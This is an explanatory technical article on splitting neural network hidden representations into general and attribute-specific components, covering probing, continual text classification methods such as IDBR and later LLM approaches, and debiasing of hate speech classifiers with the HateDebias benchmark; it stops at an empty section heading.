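# Separating General from Attribute-Specific Information in a Neural Network's Hidden Representations

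## What it means to split a hidden representation

A neural network that processes text first converts the words into vectors, which are lists of numbers, then transforms those vectors layer by layer until it produces an output. The vector it computes for an input at a given layer is a hidden representation. This vector usually contains several kinds of information. For example, the vector for a product review contains information about the reviewer's opinion, which a sentiment classifier needs, and may also contain traces of the reviewer's age, gender or dialect, which the classifier does not need. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have developed methods that divide the vector into a general component, meant for information useful across tasks or attributes, and an attribute-specific component, meant for information about one attribute, bias or task. Most of these methods train the network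 with additional objectives.

### Why one vector carries so much

Much of this research starts from BERT, a language model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google introduced in *BERT* (2018). BERT is an encoder, a network that outputs vectors rather than text, and it is small by present standards. The base version has 12 layers, each of which computes 768 numbers for every token (a word or a piece of a word). Every input begins with a special marker, whose final vector represents the whole text. To build a sentiment classifier, an engineer attaches one output layer to that vector and trains the whole network a little further on labelled reviews.

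Devlin and colleagues first pre-trained the network on about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, using two exercises. In one, they picked 15% of the tokens at random, blanked out most of them, and trained the network to predict the originals from the words on both sides. In the other, they trained it to tell whether two passages had been next to each other in the source text. Neither exercise has labels for dialect or gender. But a writer's dialect helps narrow down a missing word, as do topic, grammar and tone, so using this information lowers the network's error. Nothing in the exercises makes the network store each kind of information in separate places among the 768 numbers. Zhang, van de Meent and Wallace (2021) call the resulting representations "monolithic vectors" in *Disentangling Representations of Text by Masking Transformers*.

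The traces of personal attributes are measurable. Lauscher, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *SocioProbe*, found gender and age in the vectors of several pre-trained models, sometimes spread over many layers, though they also concluded that models need a lot of pre-training text to pick such things up. Pre-training is not even necessary. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a small recurrent network to predict whether a tweet had contained a positive or a negative emoji, on data where sentiment and the author's race were unrelated. A classifier could then read race from the network's vectors with 64.5% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. (The race labels came from an algorithm that used location and wording, so they are partly labels of dialect.)

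### Why people want the two apart

Elazar and Goldberg were concerned with fairness in decisions such as credit ratings, insurance rates and hiring. Deleting the "gender" field from an application does little if the applicant's writing reveals their gender. But if a decision rule uses only a vector from which nobody can predict gender, its decisions cannot vary with gender.

Others want to keep models from relying on shortcuts. In collections of tweets rated for toxicity, African American English co-occurs with the label "toxic", and models trained on them flag harmless tweets by Black users too often. Zhang and colleagues hoped that separating dialect from toxicity would prevent this. They also wanted interpretability, since dividing a vector into labelled parts makes it easier to see which part a prediction depends on.

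Splitting a representation can also help a network transfer to new settings, and the early evidence for this comes from images. In *Domain Separation Networks*, Bousmalis, Trigeorgis and colleagues (2016) trained a classifier on street photographs of house numbers and applied it to handwritten digits for which it had seen no labels. Without any adaptation, it got 59.2% right. An existing method that makes the vectors of the two image collections hard to tell apart raised this to 70.7%. Also giving each collection a private component, so that the shared component did not have to encode what was specific to either, raised it to 82.7%. The gain was much smaller for transfer from computer-drawn to real traffic signs, where the private components raised accuracy from 92.9% to 93.1%.

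### The template

The methods for text mostly share one design, and Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Continual Learning for Text Classification with Information Disentanglement Based Regularization*, give it in its clearest form. An encoder B turns a text x into a hidden representation:

h = B(x)

Two further small networks, the extractors G and S, each read the whole of h:

g = G(h) and s = S(h)

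Here g is the general component and s is the attribute-specific one. Auxiliary objectives, which are losses added to the main task's loss, act on each. Huang and colleagues trained one classifier on a sequence of tasks. They attached a small classifier to g to predict the order of sentences, and another to s to predict which task the text came from. The main classifier takes g and s, joined end to end, as input.

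Auxiliary objectives differ in direction, and much depends on this. Both of the small classifiers just described put information *into* a component. Other objectives keep information *out*. Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2023), in *A Novel Information-Theoretic Objective to Disentangle Representations for Fair Classification*, write the usual loss of that sort as

L = L_task + λ · R

where R is a penalty that grows with the attribute information left in the representation, and λ sets how much the penalty counts against accuracy on the task.

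In a good split, g keeps what the main task needs, s holds the attribute, and g does not reveal the attribute. Each condition is trivial to meet alone. G can copy h unchanged to keep everything the task needs, S can copy h unchanged to hold the attribute, and G can output only zeros to reveal nothing. Meeting all three at once is hard, and it is harder when the task label and the attribute are correlated. In that case, as Colombo and colleagues point out, a g that fully captures the label must carry at least as much information about the attribute as the label does.

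s can be trained to predict either an attribute value or an identifier. An attribute value, such as female or male, describes a single example, while an identifier indicates only which task, dataset or type of bias the example belongs to. In *HateDebias*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained a hate-speech classifier on four batches of tweets, one each for bias by age, gender, country and ethnicity, and trained s to predict the batch. Two tweets in the gender batch, one by a woman and one by a man, have the same identifier but different attribute values, so s could predict every identifier correctly and still contain no information about anyone's gender.

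### Measuring what a component holds

A probe is a classifier that researchers train on a frozen network's representation to see what they can predict from it. Researchers train a fresh probe from scratch after the split is finished, so it plays no part in producing the split. This matters because several methods train the encoder to defeat a classifier that learns alongside it, and an encoder that defeats that classifier may not defeat others. Elazar and Goldberg say that an attribute has *leaked* if some classifier, trained on the finished vectors of a component meant to be free of that attribute, predicts it better than chance. The attribute is *guarded* if no such classifier exists. One successful probe is therefore enough to prove leakage, but a failed probe does not prove that the attribute is guarded, because another probe might succeed.

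Behind the probe stands a quantity that does not depend on any choice of classifier. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a survey of the technique, describes training a probe as a way of estimating it. For a component g and an attribute a that take separate values, the definition is

I(g; a) = Σ p(g, a) · log₂ [ p(g, a) / (p(g) · p(a)) ]

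with the sum running over all pairs of values and the result in bits. Zero means independence. Suppose a collection holds 50 texts by women and 50 by men, and g takes only the values "high" and "low". If g is high for 40 of the women and 10 of the men, a probe that answers "woman" whenever g is high is right 80% of the time. Before seeing g, the uncertainty about gender is 1 bit. After seeing it, 0.72 bits remain, so the mutual information is 0.28 bits. An accuracy that sounds high can go with a fairly modest amount of information.

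Earlier research used probes to recover users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the chat model Llama-2-Chat-13B with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98, and took this as evidence that the model builds an internal picture of its user. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares these results with a classifier that uses no language model and sees only short word and letter sequences from the conversation. This classifier reaches 0.92 to 0.98, so the probe results cannot establish that the model forms such a picture. The objection matters less for leakage, since anyone who holds the hidden vector can read off the user's gender whether or not the model forms one.

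A probe also cannot show that the network uses the information the probe finds, which Belinkov counts among the main limits of the method. For example, in *It's How You Ask* (2026), linear probes on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct recovered the gender of the name at the end of a message with accuracy of up to 0.717, yet the name had no effect on the model's outputs.

### A two-number example

Let the task label y and the attribute a each be 0 or 1, equally often and independently of each other, and let the encoder produce just two numbers:

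h = (y + a, a)

Call them h₁ and h₂. The four possible cases give h = (0, 0), (1, 1), (1, 0) and (2, 1).

One possible split is g = h₁ and s = h₂. The attribute-specific component s equals a, so it predicts a perfectly. The two components together also predict y perfectly, because y = g − s. Training is therefore complete by the template's measures. But a must be 0 when g is 0 and 1 when g is 2, so only g = 1 leaves a undetermined. A newly trained probe on g is therefore right in 75% of cases, and I(g; a) is half a bit.

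Choose g = h₁ − h₂ instead, with s as before. Then g equals y and contains nothing about a.

| Choice of g (s = h₂ in both) | y from g and s | a from s | y from g alone | a from g alone | I(g; a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g = h₁ | 100% | 100% | 75% | 75% | 0.5 bits |
| g = h₁ − h₂ | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0 bits |

The main loss and the loss on s act on the columns for y from both components and for a from s. Those columns are the same across the choices, so these losses don't favour the clean one. Training s to contain the attribute does not by itself remove it from g, because both extractors read the same h and G can still copy whatever S copies.

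Making the main classifier read g alone would rule out g = h₁, which predicts y correctly only 75% of the time, but it would not necessarily keep a out of g in real systems, where g is a long vector. Lin and colleagues gave g and s the same length as h, so G could copy all of h into g, which would allow perfect prediction of y but also reveal a completely. Training therefore needs an objective that discourages g from containing information about the attribute. Bousmalis and colleagues used, among other things, a penalty that pushes the shared and private components towards being orthogonal. In the example, once both numbers are centred on their averages, such a penalty would apply to g = h₁, which tends to rise with a, but not to g = h₁ − h₂. However, it detects only linear relations. If g is 0 whenever a is 0, and either −1 or +1 with equal probability whenever a is 1, the product of g and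 a averages zero even though g² equals a.

Computing the clean choice requires h₂, the number that holds the attribute. Discarding h₂ first would leave only y + a, with no way to remove a. Statisticians call a number like h₂ a suppressor variable. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) uses the same construction to show how such a variable makes explanations of a model's decisions misleading. The correct weights are 1 and −1, so the nuisance number looks as important as the one that carries the signal, although the subtraction removes every trace of the nuisance from the result. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) uses a nearly identical example to question what it means for a model to "use" a feature. An extractor's heavy reliance on the attribute as an input is therefore no evidence of leakage, which can only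 be determined from the extractor's output.

### Four ways to test a split

The easiest test is an ablation, in which researchers retrain the system without one of the auxiliary losses and see what gets worse. If fairness or accuracy drops, the loss was useful, but it may not have separated anything. An extra loss can also help by keeping the network from changing too much between tasks.

Researchers test the separation directly by training a new probe to predict the attribute from g, where it should do no better than chance. Ideally, they also train another to predict the attribute from s.

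A correlation shift instead tests the classifier's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues trained on film reviews in which 85% of the dramas had positive reviews and 85% of the horror films had negative ones, then tested on reviews in which genre and sentiment were unrelated. A sentiment classifier that relied on genre does badly on positive reviews of horror films. This test does not detect attribute information in g that has no effect on the classifier.

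An intervention test changes one component inside the running model and checks which outputs change. *RAVEL* (2024) applies this test to facts that language models hold about cities and other entities. Its Cause score measures whether the intended attribute changes, its Iso score measures whether the other attributes stay the same, and its Disentangle score combines the two. Every method it compared left most attributes entangled with the continent attribute.

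## Generic and task-specific spaces in continual text classification

Continual learning means training one model on a sequence of tasks while keeping it good at all of them. For example, a company that sorts customer messages might add new categories every few months and want to avoid retraining on all its past data. Training on a new task changes weights that earlier tasks depend on, so accuracy on those tasks can collapse, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Huang and colleagues designed their two extractors, G for the general component g and S for the task-specific component s, to limit this forgetting. When they trained BERT on three text classification tasks in turn without any protection against forgetting, its average accuracy across the three ended at 34.45%, compared with 74.16% when they trained it on all three at once.

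Two remedies were already common: replay, which stores some old examples and mixes them into later training, and regularization, which penalizes large changes to the model's weights or hidden vectors. Huang and colleagues objected that existing penalties constrained all information equally. Knowledge of syntax should be about as useful for the fifth task as for the first, so the model can preserve it. Noticing words like "good" and "bad" helps with sentiment but much less with sorting news by topic, so the model may need to change how it represents that information. Their method, information disentanglement based regularization (IDBR), therefore splits the hidden vector into components and penalizes changes to each separately.

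### How IDBR trains the two components

BERT turns a text x into a vector of 768 numbers, h = B(x). The extractors G and S each apply one linear layer to h, followed by the tanh function, which maps every number to the range from −1 to 1. Each extractor outputs 128 numbers, which is too few to copy all of h but far more than is needed to record which of five tasks a text came from.

The loss on g adapts next-sentence prediction, one of the exercises used in BERT's pre-training. Huang and colleagues inserted a separator marker into each text to divide it into two segments, and made a second version, x̃, with the segments swapped. A small classifier must tell from g which version it has:

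L_nsp = CE(f_nsp(G(B(x))), 0) + CE(f_nsp(G(B(x̃))), 1)

CE is cross-entropy, which is low when the classifier gives a high probability to the correct answer. Training averages it over all texts. The exercise needs no human labels, and recognising that one segment follows from another should help with any kind of text.

The loss on s is task-identifier prediction. If z is the number of the task that x came from, a second small classifier must recover it:

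L_task = CE(f_task(s), z)

The main classifier predicts the label y from both components:

L_cls = CE(f_cls(g, s), y)

It chooses among the classes of all the tasks, and at test time it does not receive the task identifier.

The other two losses are the penalties against forgetting. Before training on a new task, Huang and colleagues ran the current model on every text they were about to use and saved the vectors, g_old and s_old. During training they penalised the straight-line distance between the saved vectors and the new ones:

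L_reg,g = ‖g_old − g‖₂ and L_reg,s = ‖s_old − s‖₂

The full objective is

L = L_cls + L_nsp + L_task + λ_g · L_reg,g + λ_s · L_reg,s

For texts from the new task, Huang and colleagues set λ_g to 0.25 and picked the best λ_s from 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25. For stored texts from old tasks, they used values ten times as large. The penalty on moving s could therefore be weaker than the penalty on moving g, or equal to it.

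IDBR also uses replay, with a memory of only 1% of past examples. After each task, it uses K-means, which groups similar vectors, to divide the training texts into as many clusters as there are places in the memory. It then stores the text nearest the centre of each cluster. For a news dataset with 8,000 training texts, it stores 80 texts, one from each of 80 clusters. Every ten training steps, the model also trains on batches from the memory.

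### How much the split adds

Huang and colleagues used five datasets: AG News (news topics), Yelp and Amazon (review ratings), DBPedia (types of Wikipedia article) and Yahoo (topics of questions and answers). They drew 2,000 training texts per class and tested three sequences of three tasks and three sequences of all five. The table gives average accuracy over all tasks in a sequence after training on the last one.

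| Method | Three tasks | Five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Training in sequence, no protection | 34.45% | 30.34% |
| Replay | 70.29% | 69.67% |
| Replay and one penalty on the hidden vector | 71.77% | 72.74% |
| IDBR | 72.53% | 73.19% |
| Training on all tasks at once | 74.16% | 75.09% |

Replay closes about 90% of the gap between unprotected training and training on everything at once. Compared with plain regularization, which has a single penalty, IDBR gains 0.76 points on three tasks and 0.45 on five. These gains are about a third and a fifth, respectively, of the gap that plain regularization leaves. The improvement is small but probably real, since it appears in all six orders and the paired tests give p-values of 0.018 and 0.009. Choosing the stored texts by K-means rather than at random accounts for 0.15 points on three tasks.

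With the full 115,000 training texts per task, IDBR reached 76.3%. An earlier BERT method that stored every example had reached 70.7% or 74.3%, depending on who ran it. Another method, which used the language model GPT-2 to generate replay examples, reached 76.5% but needed to know the task at test time.

The ablations suggest where the gain comes from. On one order of five tasks, plain regularization reached 73.03%, IDBR without next-sentence prediction 73.17%, IDBR without task-identifier prediction 73.29%, and the full method 73.72%. Huang and colleagues concluded that the two auxiliary objectives complement each other, and the results give some support for this. However, IDBR had its largest lead on this five-task order (0.69 points, against 0.35 and 0.31 on the other two), and each result is an average of only three runs. Gains of 0.14 and 0.26 points over plain regularization are therefore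 weak evidence that either objective helps on its own.

A second ablation removed one of the penalties. Averaged over all three five-task orders, penalising changes in s alone gave 72.40%, in g alone 72.57%, and in both 73.19%. Either penalty alone did slightly worse than plain regularization (72.74%). Leaving the task-specific component free to change made the model forget what it had learned about old tasks, although the original motivation might seem to recommend it. Penalising changes in g helped more than penalising changes in s, as Huang and colleagues had predicted, but by only 0.17 points.

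### Whether g hides the task

The ablations show that the extra losses help a little, but they don't show that the losses separate general from task-specific information. Huang and colleagues' direct evidence for separation is a plot made with t-SNE, a technique that draws long vectors as points in two dimensions and tends to keep near neighbours close together. After one three-task sequence, the points from different tasks were more mixed in the plot of g than in the plot of s. This suggests that the two components differ. But t-SNE discards most of the structure of 128-number vectors, and tasks that look mixed in the plot may be easy to separate in the original space. Huang and colleagues could have tested this easily by training a fresh probe to predict the task from g, but they did not.

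Such a probe may well succeed, because no loss in the objective penalises task information in g. The classification loss may even encourage it. The main classifier takes both g and s as input, and no two tasks in the three-task sequences share a class, so a g that identified the class would also identify the task. Information about the kind of text could also help with next-sentence prediction, because the clues to the right order may differ between a news story and a question followed by its answer.

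The gain in accuracy might not come from separating general from specific knowledge. Tao, Feng and Zhao (2023), in *Can BERT Refrain from Forgetting on Sequential Tasks?*, trained BERT on the same five datasets in sequence, without replay or penalties. They then froze it and trained a new linear classifier for each task on its vectors. Average accuracy was between 75.2% and 76.8% across four task orders, compared with 78.9% for a model trained on all the tasks together. So most of the information needed for the old tasks was still in BERT's vectors, even though models trained this way can score close to zero on their first task.

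Tao and colleagues concluded that the failure occurred because tasks overlapped in the vector space. Classes from the same task stayed apart, but classes from different tasks came to occupy the same regions. Their new classifiers avoided this problem because each handled a single task and did not have to identify which task a text belonged to. If this is how BERT forgets, predicting task identifiers may help IDBR by keeping the tasks distinguishable, whether or not g becomes general.

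### Adding the missing loss

Kang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving LLMs via Continual Instruction Tuning*, added an objective of the kind that IDBR lacks. Their method, MoE-CL, freezes a large language model and trains LoRA adapters, pairs of small matrices whose product adds a correction to a large weight matrix. One adapter is shared across tasks, and each task also has its own. At each adapted layer, the output is a weighted sum of the shared vector z_s and the task's own vector z_t, with weights that depend on the input. A classifier called the discriminator tries to predict the task from z_s, and its error enters the main loss with a minus sign:

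L = L_SFT − α · L_GAN

L_SFT is the task loss, L_GAN is the discriminator's cross-entropy, and α is 0.1. The shared adapter thus lowers the total loss by making the discriminator fail.

With Llama 2 as the base model, MoE-CL averaged 80.5% on four of the datasets that Huang and colleagues used, compared with 76.6% for separate adapters for each task and 78.2% for the best earlier method. Kang and colleagues also found that removing the discriminator lowered accuracy and increased forgetting. But they did not train a new probe to check whether z_s had lost the task information. It may not have, because the method appears to train on one task at a time without stored examples. If so, the discriminator's correct answer is the same throughout each stage, and it can learn to give that answer without using z_s.

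Later comparisons of MoE-CL's accuracy are mixed. Siddika, Hossen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Subspace-to-Expert Sharing for Task-Agnostic Continual Learning*, reran it with a newer model, Qwen3-4B. On one ordering of the same four tasks, its final accuracy was 68.1%, compared with 71.4% for a single adapter trained on the tasks in sequence. On TRACE, a more varied benchmark whose eight tasks include Chinese stance detection, code completion and meeting summarization, it performed best of the existing methods they tested.

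### Shared weights and shared features

Many newer methods for large language models apply the distinction between shared and task-specific to a model's weights rather than to the contents of a vector. A set of weights is "shared" if several tasks use it, whether or not the vectors it helps to compute reveal the task.

SETA, proposed by Siddika and colleagues, is an example. It divides one of the matrices in each attention layer into square blocks and selects, for each new task, the blocks with the strongest training signal. If an earlier task has already trained a selected block, SETA compares the directions of the two tasks' updates. When they are similar enough, the block joins a shared "expert", which later training can still change, with a penalty for moving away from its previous values. Otherwise, SETA keeps the old version frozen and trains a separate copy for the new task. At test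 time, small gates set how strongly each expert contributes to each token. Siddika and colleagues describe their subspaces as boundaries found from gradients, not a "semantically disentangled latent space".

SETA forgets little. On TRACE with LLaMA-3-8B, its average final score was 54.7, compared with 53.1 for MoE-CL, and scores on earlier tasks fell by an average of 1.3 points after their training, compared with 4.7. The frozen experts seem to be responsible for this. When Siddika and colleagues removed the shared experts on Qwen3-4B, the final score rose from 49.2 to 51.7. As they acknowledge, this gives no sign that sharing helps. It does not show that sharing is harmful either, because it was a single run and two runs of the simplest baseline differed by 4.7 points.

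An overlapping group of authors moved the idea back to hidden representations. Hossen, Siddika and colleagues (2026), in *CRAFT*, leave all the model's weights alone and learn small edits to its hidden vectors:

h → h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

R has only a few rows, all at right angles to each other, so the edit changes h in only a few directions. Tasks with similar outputs share most of their edits, and each task also has a private edit in the deepest layers. On TRACE, with a Llama model of about one billion parameters, CRAFT scored 39.5, against 36.1 for the best existing method. Removing the private edits at test time lowered the score to 33.8, even with the correct shared edit loaded.

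That drop of 5.7 points overstates how much a private component is worth, because the shared edits had been trained to work with the private ones. When Hossen and colleagues trained a version without private edits from the start, it scored 45.3 on the validation data, only 1.4 points below the full method's 46.7.

*From Weights to Features* (Ning, Xue and colleagues, 2026) is closest to Huang and colleagues' original idea of keeping some information fixed while letting other information change. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Features tend to respond to a single concept more often than individual neurons do. The dictionary has 16,384 features per layer and stays fixed throughout training.

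For each task, every feature i receives a score m_i between 0 and 1 according to how strongly the task's texts activate it and similar features. Let d_i be the average amount by which training has changed the feature, and F the number of features. Two penalties then apply:

L_protect = (1/F) Σ (1 − m_i) · max(0, d_i − ε_s)²

L_guide = (1/F) Σ max(0, ε_p · m_i − d_i)²

The first penalty discourages features the task does not use from changing by more than a small allowance, ε_s. The second requires features the task does use to change by at least a minimum set by ε_p. IDBR can let s change but has no comparable penalty to make it change. In a single-run ablation on TRACE with Gemma-2 9B, the average score was 0.351 with neither penalty, 0.480 with only the first, 0.385 with only the second and 0.538 with both.

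This version, which stores no old data, averaged 0.539 over three runs. Elastic weight consolidation, a standard method that penalises changes to important weights, scored 0.524, but the difference is within the variation between runs. A version that stores hidden vectors from 200 old texts per task reached 0.559. O-LoRA, which gives every task its own adapter, did better than both versions, with 0.627.

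Ning and colleagues did test separation, but a different kind from hiding the task in g. They took the features most relevant to each of two tasks and trained a classifier to tell from a feature's direction which task it belonged to. They scored the classifier by AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen feature of one task above a randomly chosen feature of the other, so guessing gives 0.50. The AUC was 0.87 to 0.88 for features and 0.50 for individual neurons chosen by their importance to each task. The comparison is imperfect because the features and neurons were also selected by different measures.

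In a second test, they calculated how much protecting one task would restrict another. Protecting the neurons important to one task restricted the other task's features 91% to 96% as much as the first task's own. Protecting features instead reduced this to between 43% and 61%. So the dictionary separates what different tasks use much better than neurons do, but a good deal of overlap remains.

Researchers also continue to separate shared from task-specific information in the weights. *ChainLoRA* (2026) splits each task's update into a shared and a task-specific component, and encourages the task-specific components to be orthogonal to the shared component and to one another.

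### Recognising the task at test time

A model with separate components for separate tasks must select which ones to use for each new input. Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Anchored Representation Shaping for Pre-Trained Model-Based Continual Learning*, argue that this selection has become the main bottleneck for methods built on pre-trained models. In their image classification experiments, the accuracy of existing methods fell steadily as the number of tasks grew, but stayed almost flat when the methods were given each image's task.

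On a benchmark of 200 classes divided into 40 tasks, one strong method, TUNA, picked a class from the correct task 75.7% of the time and the correct class 75.3% of the time. Almost all of its errors were therefore classes from the wrong task.

The number of tasks and classes explains part of this result. With five classes per task, a wrong class picked at random from the other 199 would belong to a different task 98% of the time. Telling a model the task also reduces its choice from 200 classes to five, which raises any classifier's accuracy. Xu and colleagues note that such benchmarks usually assign classes to tasks at random, so the boundaries between tasks have little meaning. The pattern reverses on VTAB, where the five tasks come from quite different image collections. One method found the correct task 99.5% of the time but the correct class only 92.3%.

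The results for language models fit this. The tasks in TRACE look very different from one another and are easy to recognise. CRAFT applies linear classifiers to the hidden vectors computed with only the shared edits loaded, and averages their predictions over several prompts from the same task. The classifiers identified every task correctly, so the method scored the same as when Hossen and colleagues supplied the correct task. The vectors computed with the "shared" edits therefore contain enough information to identify the task, and CRAFT depends on this. SETA's gates came within 0.05 points of perfect routing in its standard configuration, and within 1.5 points in a larger one.

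Xu and colleagues' own remedy is a small module called TAILS, which sits between a pre-trained encoder and its classifier. It corrects each input's vector based on a comparison with stored vectors from all earlier tasks. Its loss has three terms that closely resemble parts of IDBR: one for the correct class, one for the correct task identifier, and one that keeps the corrected vector close to the original. But TAILS puts task information into the same vector that the classifier uses, without splitting that vector into generic and task-specific parts.

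TAILS raised SimpleCIL's accuracy on a benchmark of car models from 37.7% to 64.4%, and TUNA's from 76.6% to 78.1%. SimpleCIL is a basic method that compares each image with an average vector for each class. The task-identifier term contributes modestly. On another image benchmark, removing it lowered accuracy from 54.9% to 54.1% for SimpleCIL and from 65.3% to 64.9% for TUNA.

What counts as task-specific also depends on where researchers draw the boundaries between tasks. In *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning*, Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to imitate another whose weights changed gradually. They divided the same change into different numbers of tasks, keeping the total amount of training fixed. When they used more tasks, the network retained more of what resembled the final task and less of what did not.

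Huang and colleagues' five-task sequences contain a boundary of this sort. The Amazon and Yelp review datasets share the same five rating classes but are separate tasks. The loss on s therefore trains s to distinguish Amazon reviews from Yelp reviews, although the correct label never depends on the site.

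## Predicting bias identifiers in hate speech detection

People who run a hate speech classifier may discover one unfair pattern in it after another. HateDebias, the benchmark by Lin and colleagues, simulates this. The model always has to decide whether a tweet is hate speech, but training runs in four stages, each of which tries to reduce the bias connected with one attribute of the tweets' authors. Lin and colleagues' method, CLF, takes most of its design from IDBR. The main change is that CLF trains s to predict which bias a tweet belongs to, whereas IDBR trained it to predict the task. The task is usually easy to predict from the text in IDBR, because a news story looks nothing like a restaurant review, but a tweet's text in HateDebias contains almost no information about which bias it belongs to.

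### The tweets and their authors

HateDebias contains 23,276 tweets, each with labels for hate speech and for its author's age, gender, country and ethnicity. The author labels come from an earlier corpus that Huang, Xing and colleagues (2020) describe in *Multilingual Twitter Corpus and Baselines for Evaluating Demographic Bias in Hate Speech Recognition* (their lead author is not the Huang of IDBR). They ran profile photos through Face++, a commercial face-analysis service, to estimate age, gender and race, and took the country from the location in the profile. They then reduced each attribute to two values, which for the English tweets were older or not older than the median age, female or male, in or outside the United States, and white or non-white.

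They deliberately ignored the tweets when assigning these labels, because if they had inferred race from wording, a classifier that treated the groups differently might only have been reacting to that wording. With these labels, the n-word in this corpus was more typical of authors whose photos Face++ classed as white, whereas earlier research that inferred race from text had linked it mainly to Black authors.

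Photos are also an imperfect guide to users' demographics. Huang, Xing and colleagues had crowd workers judge the photos of 50 English-language users, and Face++ agreed with the majority on 86% of ages, 90% of races and 94% of genders. Errors like these hide part of any unfairness if they are unrelated to how the classifier treats the tweets. For example, if the two age groups are equally large and 14% of each belongs to the other, a true gap of 10 points between them is measured as 7.2 points.

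Simple classifiers predicted these attributes from the tweets' words alone better than guessing would, most clearly for age. The tweets therefore contain some attribute-specific information for a network to separate from the general information.

Lin and colleagues randomly divided the tweets into four subsets of similar make-up and assigned one attribute to each. In the gender stage, for example, the model trains on the gender subset with a debiasing loss that targets gender. The tweets in that subset are no more about gender than the others, and the people who wrote them also have an age, a country and an ethnicity. Lin and colleagues ran the four stages in all 24 possible orders.

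### Measuring bias by false positives

A false positive here is a harmless tweet that the classifier flags as hateful, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless tweets that it flags. For each attribute, Lin and colleagues report an "equality difference" between groups. The usual formula adds up how far each group's rate is from the overall rate:

gap = Σ |FPR_group − FPR_overall|

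With two groups, the overall rate lies between the two groups' rates, so the sum equals the difference between those two rates. If a classifier flags 12% of harmless tweets by younger authors and 6% of those by older authors, the age gap is 6 percentage points. The averaged attribute bias (AAB) is the average of the four gaps, and lower is better.

AAB has some weaknesses as a measure of fairness. A classifier that never flags anything has an AAB of zero, so the score means little without the classifier's accuracy. AAB also ignores hate speech that the classifier misses. *Debiasing Static Embeddings for Hate Speech Detection* (Sun, Kim et al., 2025) examined both whether debiasing reduced the censorship of marginalized authors and whether it improved the detection of hate aimed at them. AAB covers only the first. Because AAB averages absolute differences, chance variation keeps it above zero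 even for a perfectly fair classifier. With 1,000 harmless tweets per group and a false positive rate of 10%, the gap due to chance averages about one percentage point.

### How CLF trains the two components

CLF keeps IDBR's encoder, its extractors G and S, and its classification loss L_cls. The main classifier takes both g and s as input. CLF also keeps the penalties L_g and L_s, which discourage g and s from changing between stages. From the second stage on, a small classifier predicts the bias identifier z from s, with cross-entropy loss L_task. The identifier is the number of the stage whose subset the tweet came from, regardless of the author's age or gender.

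A separate debiaser, not any of these losses, directly reduces bias. It can be any of several existing methods, and Lin and colleagues tried four. Two of them, FGM and PGD, disturb BERT's internal vectors during training so that the model learns to withstand the disturbance. FGM does this in one step and PGD in several smaller ones, and neither uses any information about who wrote the texts. The other two use the writers' attribute values. Adversarial training teaches a classifier to predict the attribute and the encoder to make it fail. Contrastive learning pulls together the vectors of matching texts from opposite groups.

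With L_d for the debiaser's loss, the full objective is

L = L_cls + α · L_d + σ · (L_g + L_s + L_task)

For the contrastive debiaser, α and σ are both 0.1.

CLF also replays old tweets, but chooses them differently from IDBR, which stored typical examples. It keeps the tweets whose assigned labels get the lowest probabilities from the current model, 10% of each subset in the contrastive version. Lin and colleagues reason that a biased model does worse on some group, so the tweets with low probabilities should include many from that group. This is plausible, but a tweet can also get a low probability because someone labelled it wrongly. The source corpus merges datasets from several research teams and reduces their various labels to hateful or not, so it probably contains a fair number of doubtful cases, which would make up a larger share of the replayed tweets than of the corpus.

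CLF also drops parts of IDBR that were meant to make g and s different. In Huang and colleagues' design, g was trained to predict the order of text segments, and the penalties on g and s could have different weights. In CLF, g has no auxiliary task and both penalties have the weight σ. Each extractor outputs 768 numbers, the same size as h, whereas IDBR's extractors output 128 each. The debiaser does not clearly favour g either, since Lin and colleagues write it as a function of the whole text. The identifier loss is therefore the only term that treats the two components differently. Without it, one could swap G and S, rearrange the classifier's inputs to match, and get the same loss. Whether the names "generic" and "bias-specific" are accurate depends on what s learns from predicting z.

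### Fairness and accuracy

The table gives AAB, with accuracy in brackets, for the main comparisons. Results for training in stages are averages over the 24 orders.

| Training | No debiaser | PGD | FGM | Adversarial | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data at once | 5.58 (85.90%) | 4.37 (86.79%) | 4.78 (87.19%) | 5.95 (85.48%) | 5.81 (88.12%) |
| In stages, no protection | 6.17 (86.73%) | 5.90 (87.14%) | 6.10 (87.07%) | 6.84 (88.14%) | 6.12 (86.59%) |
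| In stages, ordinary replay | – | 6.02 (88.68%) | 6.17 (88.64%) | 6.20 (87.17%) | 6.26 (87.19%) |
| IDBR | – | – | – | 6.51 (88.74%) | 5.63 (87.57%) |
| CLF | – | 5.94 (87.16%) | 5.67 (86.37%) | 4.88 (83.85%) | 4.36 (83.94%) |

With the contrastive debiaser, CLF has an AAB of 4.36, against 5.63 for IDBR. A paired test over the orders gives a p-value of about 0.0002, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But accuracy falls from 87.57% to 83.94%, which means about 29% more mistakes. Lin and colleagues call the loss in performance slight, but an operator who has to review the mistakes might disagree.

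Joint training with PGD matches the best version of CLF on fairness (4.37) and is almost three points more accurate. It needs all the data at once, which the staged setting rules out. Still, these results favour the simpler method for an operator who has kept the old tweets and has the resources to retrain.

CLF trains G and S with the same losses whichever debiaser it uses. With PGD it does no better than unprotected training in stages (5.94 against 5.90), and with FGM it improves AAB by 0.43 points. The big improvements come only with the two debiasers that receive the authors' attribute values. The identifier loss and the penalties are therefore not enough by themselves, and neither are those two debiasers, which leave AAB at 6.12 or higher without CLF.

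### Do the stages act on their own attributes?

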